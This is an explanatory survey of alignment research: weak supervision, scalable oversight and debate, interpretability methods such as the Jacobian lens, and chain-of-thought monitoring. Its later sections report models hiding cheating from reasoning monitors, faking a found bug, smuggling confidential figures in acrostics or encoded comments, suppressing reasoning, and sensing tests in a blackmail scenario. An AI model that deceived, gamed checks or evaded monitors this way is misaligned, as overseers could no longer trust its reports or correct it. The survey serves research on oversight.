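By 2025 developers were using written documents alongside comparisons, an approach Anthropic introduced in 2022 as constitutional AI. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. Then, in a step called AI feedback, a model instead of a person compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Anthropic's early constitution borrowed from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a much longer text that mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants.

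OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. It sets out how the company's models should behave and, when instructions conflict, gives priority to OpenAI's, then to those of the businesses that build on the model, then to the user's. In deliberative alignment, the method that Schoen's group adapted to reduce covert actions, the model learns the text of the relevant rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers.

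With these documents, people are again writing goals by hand, which researchers had wanted to stop doing. But the writers no longer have to turn common sense into a formula. A language model is trained on millions of descriptions of people being considerate or careless, so it can apply a document's words to situations the writers never thought of.

This weakens the asymmetry in one respect. What people value is a fact about the world, and human writing contains a lot of evidence about it. A model that mispredicts which acts people call cruel will also mispredict text, and training corrects those errors. But a model can know what people value without acting on it. After Betley's group trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, although it could presumably predict as well as before that people would be horrified. Steinhardt described this separation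 between knowing values and acting on them.

The asymmetry is also visible in how companies now train models for capability. For mathematics and programming, they use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check automatically, millions of times over. No program can check in the same way whether an answer was honest or kind, so feedback on those qualities comes from a person, or from another model that applies guidelines written by people.

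### How much of the request remains

Steinhardt asked for algorithms that learn values so that nobody has to code them, and for frameworks beyond inverse reinforcement learning. Learning from comparisons met that request. It is a research program that companies also use to train their products, and it absorbed the choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning. The more ambitious plan to infer human values from people's everyday conduct has stalled, and the major developers report training their assistants with comparisons, written rules and model graders instead. Steinhardt had expected that plan to be difficult, because people often act immorally and their current actions don't match their long-term ideals.

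Assistance games are a smaller research program. Unlike in the comparison method, the system remains unsure of its goal and has a reason to accept correction while it works. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a way to train a chatbot like this, which was still only a plan in 2025. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it.

Steinhardt wanted weakly supervised learning to provide methods guaranteed to recover hidden values, but nobody has such methods yet. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any such method needs assumptions about people that can't be learned from the evidence, and researchers haven't agreed on which assumptions to use. Nobody has dealt with Steinhardt's observation that people are wrong about their own values, either. Comparisons record the judges' current opinions, including their mistakes. A constitution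 can aim for something better, but it then depends on what its writers think is better, and they currently work for the companies that sell the models.

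## Learning from scarce or unreliable human judgement

People may have too little time to judge every case, or may judge cases wrongly. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt worries mostly about wrong judgements. He calls inferring values "an at most weakly supervised problem". Even if someone labelled thousands of situations as good or bad, he expects the labels would contain systematic errors, because people are often wrong about what they value. Their behaviour is no more reliable as evidence of their values, partly because those values change over time.

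More labels can correct random errors but not systematic ones, such as always marking old letters as rubbish. If five people each judge cases correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time, and a larger group would do better. But if all five are wrong about the same 20% of cases, their majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding more people who make the same mistakes doesn't help. This is why Steinhardt wanted theory about recovering hidden quantities, such as the right answer, from indirect evidence.

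### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

One such theory was already developing in 2015. Three classifiers, which may be people or programs, answer the same yes/no questions, and the true answer is "yes" half the time. Nobody knows which answers are right. Score each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, and write v₁, v₂ and v₃ for the three answers and y for the truth. The product v₁y is +1 when the first classifier is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

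a₁ = 2 × accuracy − 1

Nobody can calculate this directly, because y is unknown. But anyone can calculate how often two classifiers agree, which is the average of v₁v₂. Since y² is always 1, v₁v₂ equals v₁y × v₂y, and if the classifiers make their mistakes independently, the average of that product is the product of the averages:

c₁₂ = a₁a₂, c₁₃ = a₁a₃, c₂₃ = a₂a₃

These are three equations with three unknowns, and they give

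a₁ = √(c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃)

Suppose the averages are c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24. Then a₁ = √0.64 = 0.8, so the first classifier is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to estimate how accurate sources of labels are.

The formula gives the size of a₁ but not its sign. Classifiers that are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as classifiers wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so we also have to assume that most of them are better than chance. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) makes this assumption for groups of any size. Its examples are boards of doctors discussing a tumour and panels reviewing grant applications, where nobody has measured the members'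 reliability.

The other assumption, that the classifiers make mistakes independently, is harder to defend. Suppose the first two classifiers have the same accuracies as before but were trained on the same flawed textbook, so they make the same mistake on 7.5% of the questions instead of the 2% expected by chance. They agree more often, so c₁₂ rises to 0.70, even though the third classifier hasn't changed.

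| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimate if mistakes are independent | Estimate if the first two share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Third | 70% | 70% | 67% |

Because the method counts shared mistakes as evidence of skill, it overestimates the accuracy of the two classifiers that used the bad textbook and underestimates the accuracy of the one that didn't. This error can't be detected from the three agreement figures unless c₁₂ exceeds 0.75, when the formula gives an impossible accuracy above 100%.

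A fourth classifier makes it possible to check whether mistakes are independent. If they all are, c₁₂c₃₄ and c₁₃c₂₄ both equal a₁a₂a₃a₄. If two classifiers share mistakes, the two products usually differ. Parisi and colleagues study what they call a cartel, a group of classifiers that all aim at the same wrong target. They show that a single cartel produces a recognisable pattern in the agreement figures, and that their method of combining answers can tolerate a small cartel even when its members are unknown.

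Steinhardt's fear corresponds to a cartel that includes every judge. Suppose three judges each follow their society's custom 90% of the time, and the custom is wrong on one question in four. If their lapses are independent of each other and of whether the custom is wrong, each judge is right 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). But they agree with each other exactly as often as independent judges who are right 90% of the time, so the method reports 90%. Adding judges from the same society wouldn't change the result.

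### Steinhardt's own theorems

Steinhardt and Liang's *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016) extended the method from counting mistakes to the graded losses used to train models. The model predicts by adding up evidence from three parts of the input, which must be independent of each other once the right answer is fixed. For the spam filter, the parts might be the wording, the sender's address and the attachments. The model is probably right if all three point to the same answer and probably wrong if they don't.

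They proved that the model's error can then be estimated from unlabelled examples alone. The number of examples needed grows with the number of possible answers but not with the size of the input, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as many. The new inputs can be completely different from the training data. The method relies on the independence assumption instead of the covariate shift assumption that importance weighting needs.

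Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on pictures built to satisfy the assumption, each made by taking every third pixel from three images of the same handwritten digit. They trained a model on 10,000 of these pictures, then dimmed new pictures more and more towards the edges. Their estimates of the model's error stayed accurate. Retraining the model on the dimmed pictures without labels did worse than leaving it alone when the dimming was slight, but made it far more robust when the dimming was strong. The experiment shows that the algorithm works when the theorem applies, but not how often real emails or photographs have three independent parts. Steinhardt and Liang call this the most restrictive requirement of their method, and they left open how dependent the parts could be before the estimates became inaccurate.

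Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, dropped the independence assumption. In their setting, only a fraction α of the data comes from the distribution of interest. The rest can be anything, including data chosen by an adversary who knows the method.

When the fraction α of data that is real falls below one half, an algorithm can still return a short list of answers, one of which is close to the truth. It can't always narrow the list to one answer. If 250 of 1,000 measurements are real, an adversary can use the other 750 to make three fake groups that look just as convincing, and no algorithm could tell which group is real. The list is possible because fake data that resemble the real data can shift an estimate only slightly, while fake data that differ a lot form a separate cluster. For the average of a distribution whose spread is at most σ, the closest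 answer on the list has an error of about σ/√α, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 2σ if a quarter of the data is real and 10σ if 1% is.

A few verified examples can then choose between the answers on the list, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) gives a similar guarantee for simple threshold rules when most of the crowd workers are adversaries and the others make only limited random mistakes. This work is still purely theoretical. Earlier algorithms could produce only a low-accuracy list, so the answer chosen from it was also inaccurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) addresses this weakness.

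These results come closest to what Steinhardt asked for in his essay, because they hold even when the bad labels are all wrong in the same way. They still require some data from the right distribution and a few verified cases. A pathologist can verify the label on a tumour photograph by examining more tissue, but it is unclear who could verify judgements about values. If the verifiers follow the same mistaken custom as everyone else, they will choose the answer on the list that matches it.

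### Rules in place of labels

A more practical branch of weakly supervised learning began as a way to avoid labelling by hand. In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) had users write short programs that each label some of the examples and may often be wrong. To find television interviews with Bernie Sanders, for example, one rule might run a face detector on the picture and another might search the captions for his name. Rules can also abstain, which lets the caption rule skip passages where his name is missing, since speakers stop using it once they have introduced him. The software estimates how accurate each rule is, combines the rules' votes into probabilistic labels, and trains an ordinary model on those labels. Ratner's group proved that they could recover the rules' accuracies "in a handful of settings".

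Their system Snorkel let people who weren't machine learning specialists use the approach. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) reports a user study in which subject experts built models 2.8 times faster than by hand, and predictive performance was 45.5% higher on average than after seven hours of hand labelling. Fu's group later replaced the slow estimation step with the three-way formula above, which was 170 times faster on average. They mention that weak supervision has been used in Gmail and Apple's products.

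Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found in *Weaker Than You Think* that researchers had significantly overestimated the benefits of the more elaborate methods for learning from unreliable labels. These methods needed some correctly labelled examples to choose their settings, and training directly on those examples worked better. Methods for handling images from unfamiliar sources had the same problem, doing better when researchers could choose settings using data they weren't supposed to have. Needing correct labels matters less for a company that can easily label a hundred emails than for teaching a system human values, where Steinhardt doubted that anyone could supply such labels.

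### Looking for the answer inside the model

In 2022 Steinhardt returned to the problem with a different source of evidence. A language model may have learned which statements are true, because this helps it predict text, and still write falsehoods, because it imitates people's mistakes or because the people who rate its answers can't spot them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read the answer from the numbers inside the model instead. The method uses no labels:

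1. Turn each yes/no question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no".
2. Record the model's internal activity for both statements, and subtract the average over all "yes" statements and over all "no" statements. This removes the obvious difference in wording.
3. Fit a simple formula that turns the activity into a probability that the statement is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻.
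4. Choose the formula's parameters to minimise the average of (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. Without the second term, assigning 0.5 to everything would minimize the loss. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 1.45.

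Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, including film reviews, common-sense puzzles and reading comprehension. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the questions. Their method, which uses a model's internal activity and no labels, was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards "yes" or "no", and a formula fitted with the right labels was right 83.7% of the time. The method's gain over the models' own answers was about a quarter of the formula's. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most weren't misled, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model's internal activity didn't fall.

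As with the three classifiers, the method can't determine which side is "true", since swapping the two labels gives the same loss. For simplicity, Burns and colleagues counted whichever assignment scored better, so no score could fall below 50%. They suggest identifying the true side using statements joined by "and", which are true only if both parts are.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raised a more serious objection. Other properties besides truth are always opposite for a statement and its negation. If every prompt mentions what a character called Alice thinks, then whether Alice agrees is also opposite for the two statements, and it satisfies the loss just as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why this matters in practice. Step 2 removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, and the method then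 implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is the model's knowledge, which it may not be.

Most people's answer to whether a statement is true also reverses when the statement is negated. A model trained on human writing is likely to represent what most people would say, which matches the truth on most questions. A systematic human error could therefore return through the model's internal activity, even though no person labelled anything.

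### Objectives too expensive to check

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" instead considers scarce judgement, where the true objective exists but people cannot apply it to every attempt. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward for only a few attempts. It could learn from those alone, but this would be very slow. The challenge is to use the other attempts as well, ideally so that the agent learns almost as fast as if it had seen every reward.

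One way to learn from scarce rewards is to find signals that are easier to get and that predict the true reward. From a few detailed inspections, a cleaning robot could learn that asking someone whether the room is clean is a good substitute for an inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt is even easier and mostly works. It also has to learn when these substitutes stop working. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests testing this with Atari games in which the agent gets very few real rewards and has to rely on the score displayed on the screen. The test would be harder if the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one. In the most interesting version, the agent chooses when to ask for its real reward.

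"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests several approaches to semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the simplest of which is to train a model that predicts the reward and use its predictions where the reward is missing. Companies now use reward models fitted to human preferences in this way, though the term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" is now rare. Christiano's group had shown by 2017 that the method works when people can recognise a good result.

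Reward models don't solve the harder problem of work that is too long or too difficult for a person to judge even once. A reviewer who misses a subtle error in a program will reward the program, and the reward model will learn to do the same. Most later research on scalable oversight tries to help the reviewer judge such work.

### Splitting tasks and holding debates

The 2016 paper also recommends hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent delegates parts of its task to sub-agents, which delegate in turn. Researchers applied the same idea to judging a model's work. In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. People could rate each step after reading a few pages instead of the whole book. The final summary was as good as one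 written by a person in about 5% of cases. Someone who sees only one passage can't know whether a seemingly unimportant detail will matter by the end of a novel.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner. The three researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Suppose a company has 1,024 invoices, and a system states a false total. Its opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the stated total, at least one of them must be false too, so the opponent picks a false half and asks again. After ten rounds they reach a single invoice, so the judge checks ten small additions and one invoice instead of all 1,024.

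The 2018 paper proves that a judge who can only check a single argument can settle questions whose answers have a short proof (the class NP). If debates are played perfectly, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes questions such as who wins certain complicated board games. In a small experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw only six pixels. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were chosen at random.

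The theorem assumes perfect players, and the invoice example makes debate look too easy because the opponent always knows which half is false. In a long argument, an honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the faulty step, and a dishonest debater can build arguments like that on purpose. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020 after running debates between people. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published new debate rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Their proof requires the argument to be stable, roughly meaning that small errors in judging its parts don't change the conclusion.

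Debate experiments with language models have mostly used questions about a long story that the judge can't read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model argue for different answers and quote from the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. These debaters had read a story that the judge hadn't, but a very capable system would also understand things that the judge couldn't follow even after reading them. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate on tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics and programming. Debate was better than having a single system argue for an answer that might be wrong, but on those tasks it gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

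### Critics and weak supervisors

A critic is simpler to build than a debate. One model produces an answer, another points out its flaws, and a person reads both before rating the answer. OpenAI found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Two years later it trained a critic, CriticGPT, partly on programs into which people had inserted bugs, so that the trainers knew what a good critique should find. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by paid humans in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these and found about as many real bugs as it did alone.

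The remaining method gives the judge no help and asks whether the student can do better than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns, who by then worked at OpenAI, and his colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human judge:

1. Train a weak model on correct labels and let it label new examples, including its mistakes.
2. Train a strong model on the weak model's labels.
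3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see what it could have achieved.
4. Measure how much of the difference between the weak model and the copy the strong model recovers.

If the weak model scores 60%, the copy 90% and the strong model 75%, the strong model has recovered half of the difference. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered about half, and nearly 80% when the researchers rewarded it for confidently disagreeing with its labels. On the task that matters most for assistants, predicting which answer people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about a tenth.

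A strong model can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot about language and mainly needs the labels to work out which of its abilities the researchers want it to use. This works less well as the teacher's errors become more systematic. If a small model always mistakes sarcasm for praise, a large one can easily learn to do the same. Burns's group tried to prevent this copying with the confidence reward, but a student could also be confidently wrong. A strong model may also learn human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because its training text contains so many human errors.

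Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers concerns language models that do alignment research themselves, where a whole investigation has to be judged. Weak-to-strong training suits such a system because its result is a number that a program can compute. However, the researcher model could raise that number without improving the method. A proposal without such a number would depend on human reviewers, bringing back the problem of scarce or unreliable judgement that this research was meant to remove.

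### Guarantees and measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT asked how quickly oversight gets worse as the system being overseen gets stronger. They modelled oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, each with a chess-style rating. A 400-point gap means the stronger player would normally win ten games for every one it loses. The four games were debate, the party game Mafia, finding a backdoor hidden in a program, and a simulated war game. They also calculated whether it would help to use a chain of overseers, each supervising a model slightly stronger than itself. At a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for hidden backdoors and 9.4% in the war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

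These figures come from simplified games and a fitted model, so they aren't predictions of how often a company's oversight will fail. But they do give designers an estimate of how much oversight weakens as the gap grows, which the theorems about independent mistakes don't. They also suggest that the choice of task matters a great deal. Oversight did best in debate, and even there it succeeded only about half the time.

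Oversight is a research program with its own tests, several groups and new results in 2025 and 2026, but it mostly produces measurements rather than the guarantees Steinhardt wanted. Those guarantees exist only under conditions such as independent mistakes, a few verified cases or stable arguments, and nobody knows how to check these conditions for human values. Developers have relied on experiments instead. Most of the experiments in this section work because the researchers have the right answers and can see whether the weaker judge reached them. Such an experiment can show that a judge makes fewer mistakes with help. But people wrote the answers, so if everyone involved is wrong about what they value, the answers are wrong too.

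## Transparency and formal proof

Scalable oversight judges a system mostly by what it produces. *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* describes two other research directions. Transparency would let people look inside a system to see how it decides, and formal verification would let them prove beforehand that it will never do certain things. Amodei and colleagues include neither among their five problems, but Steinhardt thought transparency would make much of the remaining work fairly easy.

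### Opaque and monolithic models

Steinhardt calls a model "opaque" when it is hard to work out how it makes its predictions. In 2015, engineers usually examined wrong predictions one at a time, looking for the parts of the input that had most influenced each one. He didn't think this was sustainable, because it took a lot of effort even for systems with narrow tasks.

Steinhardt calls learned systems "monolithic", meaning that nobody can change one part without affecting the others. Suppose one model estimates the floor area of houses from photographs, and its estimates are always 10% too low. A second model learns to predict prices from those estimates, so it learns a price per square metre that is 11% too high, and the two errors cancel. If somebody then fixes the first model, every predicted price will be 11% too high. Steinhardt quotes D. Sculley and his colleagues at Google, who had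 maintained such systems and summed up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Steinhardt remarks that a pipeline of small models can be even harder to manage than one large model. Developers have since moved towards the large model, but changing one part of its behavior can still affect others. Training on insecure code, for example, changed GPT-4o's answers about philosophy. Some large models send each word to one of many internal "experts", but mostly to save computation, and the experts' roles are set during training. Steinhardt offered no research direction for making learned models modular, and researchers have done little about it since. Companies mostly deal with this by retesting the whole model after each change.

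### What transparency could guarantee

Steinhardt writes that if an AI's decision process is transparent, "it should be relatively easy to ensure that its impact will be positive". But a transparent process can still do harm. Suppose a bank scores applicants by their income minus a penalty for the rate of unpaid loans in their neighbourhood. Anyone can read the formula, but if every bank uses it, poor neighbourhoods lose credit, businesses there close, more loans go unpaid and the penalty rises. Nobody could predict this from the formula alone, because it depends on how the neighbourhood reacts.

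The claim is more convincing for harm that a system foresees, such as a plan to deceive its users. Someone who could read the plan would know about it before it did damage, though they would still need a way to correct the system. So the useful question about current methods is how much of a system's planning they expose and whether anyone can act on the findings.

### Finding concepts in a model's activity

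A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which are the model's activity at that point. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because models store more concepts than there are numbers in the list.

A model with two numbers and three concepts shows how this can work. Let "cat" add (1, 0) to the activity, "dog" add (−0.5, 0.87) and "bridge" add (−0.5, −0.87). If the activity is (0.5, 0.87), then cat and dog are both present. Nobody could tell this from either number alone, but anyone who knows the three directions, and that concepts can only be added, can work it out.

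A sparse autoencoder is a network that looks for such directions without labels. It approximates each list of numbers x by a sum x̂ of a few directions, each multiplied by an amount that can't be negative. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the amounts)

The first term makes the sum accurate, and the second pushes most of the amounts to zero. Researchers call these directions features. People name each feature after looking at the texts in which it is strongly present.

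Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied this to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, using up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations there.

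This is probably much less than two thirds of an explanation. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. OpenAI tested its own autoencoder, which had 16 million features, by replacing GPT-4's real activity with the autoencoder's approximation. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the activity the features missed mattered a lot to its predictions.

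### Tracing a single answer

Features show which concepts are present, but not how the model gets from one to the next. In March 2025 Anthropic addressed this with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other on a single prompt. The researchers replace part of the network with a simpler one made of readable features, calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones, and discard the weak links. Then they suppress or swap features in the real model to check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

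Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model had worked out the state first, although it never mentioned Texas.

Their graph for 36 + 59 is a reason to be cautious about a model's explanations of its own reasoning. One path in the model estimated the sum, and another worked out the last digit exactly. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

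Anthropic said the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. Even then, they captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Steinhardt had made the same complaint about the methods of 2015.

### Words a model could say

A cheaper method appeared in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked only for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. They call the method the Jacobian lens:

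1. Take the activity at one layer and calculate how a tiny change in it would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones.
2. Average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts. The result is a single table of numbers J for each layer.
3. Multiply any activity at that layer by J, and then use the model's own final step to turn the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

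The highest-scoring tokens are those this activity makes the model more likely to output, now or later. The average separates what the model could output from what it happens to be outputting in one text.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

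Only about 25 of these word directions are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activity. To see how much that small part matters, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part the lens can read and the remainder, then swapped each separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Model names the new item when asked what it was thinking of (among its top five answers) | Model gives the new answer to a question with a hidden step |
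|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 88% | 60% |
| The readable part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

For the first task, the readable part was typically 6–7% of the concept's variance, and the remainder, over 90%, did almost nothing. In the questions with a hidden step, the remainder's 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the readable part. Share of variance is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone has explained. The lens covers far less of the activity than a sparse autoencoder, but it covers a part that the model relies on to reason.

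That part isn't involved in everything. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a misaligned behaviour the model has practised enough might likewise run without involving anything the lens can detect.

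### What the lens found in safety tests

One of Anthropic's tests gives a model access to a company's emails, which reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" while the model was reading about the affair, along with words such as "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised a test.

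The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words of the second kind. In 3% of runs, down from 71%, the model mentioned in its reasoning that the situation was a test. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs and refused in the large majority, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong. So the original score of zero was partly real and partly due to the model's suspicion, and the lens gave the researchers a way to separate the two. The difficulty of separating them made the results of Schoen's group on covert actions hard to interpret.

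In another case, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed plans, and "fake" before its text mentioned deception.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to correct what they found. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write an honest reflection on its conduct if somebody interrupted it during a task. It became more honest in tests even though nobody interrupted it. When it had to report on work that contained a fabricated bug, its average dishonesty, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22. In a second test, about hidden instructions to mislead users, removing the directions for such words undid only part of the improvement.

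This supports Steinhardt's claim more directly than anything else here, since the researchers could change the model's behavior by changing concepts they could read. It is also one company's study of its own models, though others can apply the lens to open models. The researchers acknowledge gaps in the lens. It reads only concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists words without the relations between them, and at some positions the list makes no sense to a person.

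### Second thoughts in 2025

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had been among the main developers of sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 it published negative results and said it would give autoencoders lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activity. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to labelled examples, detected them almost perfectly, even when the kind of request was not in its examples. Formulas built on autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

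In December the team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up on fully reverse-engineering a network and wanted to work on problems where it could measure success on current models. In May, Dan Hendrycks, lead author of the 2021 list of safety problems, and Laura Hiscott had argued that systems this complex may not have an explanation short enough for a person to understand.

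The probe result is strong evidence against using autoencoders to find something researchers can already describe and label, but weaker evidence against using them when nobody knows what to look for. For example, Miles Wang's group at OpenAI found the "toxic persona" with a sparse autoencoder, and no one could have fitted a probe to it beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues add that a probe may detect information that the model contains but doesn't use.

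Interpretability is a research program. Several groups work on it and test their explanations by intervening in the model, and its results in 2026 are better than those of 2024. But it doesn't provide the transparent decision process Steinhardt described. A developer can use it to discover that a particular model is hiding something, but not to rule this out.

### Reasoning in writing

Steinhardt expected transparency to be especially hard for AIs that make decisions "through complex series of serial computations". For a few years, the opposite was true of language models. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, so its longest series of computations is the part that people can read. Gurnee and colleagues saw this effect when they removed the ten strongest readable directions at each token inside Sonnet 4.5. The model got much worse at school mathematics problems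 if it had to answer at once, but its performance fell much less if it could write down its steps.

In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several companies and institutes published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. The paper gives two reasons why this reasoning may expose bad intentions. Models may need to write to do hard tasks, because the text is their working memory. They may also tend to write their thoughts down even when they don't need to. The first reason is more reliable, but it applies only to tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing.

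That March, OpenAI had tested the idea on a model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when OpenAI penalised the model for writing about cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Korbak's group therefore warned developers against training on the content of the reasoning. They also worried about new kinds of model that would reason without words, and recommended that companies measure monitorability and publish the results.

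A model's written reasoning isn't always complete even without such pressure. Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. But a model can easily use a hint without mentioning it, so this mostly tests the tendency to write thoughts down.

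OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models. In OpenAI's tests, the model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did, such as whether a planted hint influenced it. The score depends on the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of other cases it correctly clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% gets 0.72, and one that flags every case gets 0.

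When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most reasoning lengths. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When it wrote more, much but not all of the gap closed. In some medical questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion.

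A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but in one test this was because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. Both models smuggled out confidential figures, Sol in acrostics and picture captions and Astra in obviously encoded comments.

OpenAI also measured whether a model can control its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

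OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside innocent text. The argument from need therefore still holds, but for fewer tasks, because Astra can do far more without writing anything than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that the length of task it can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

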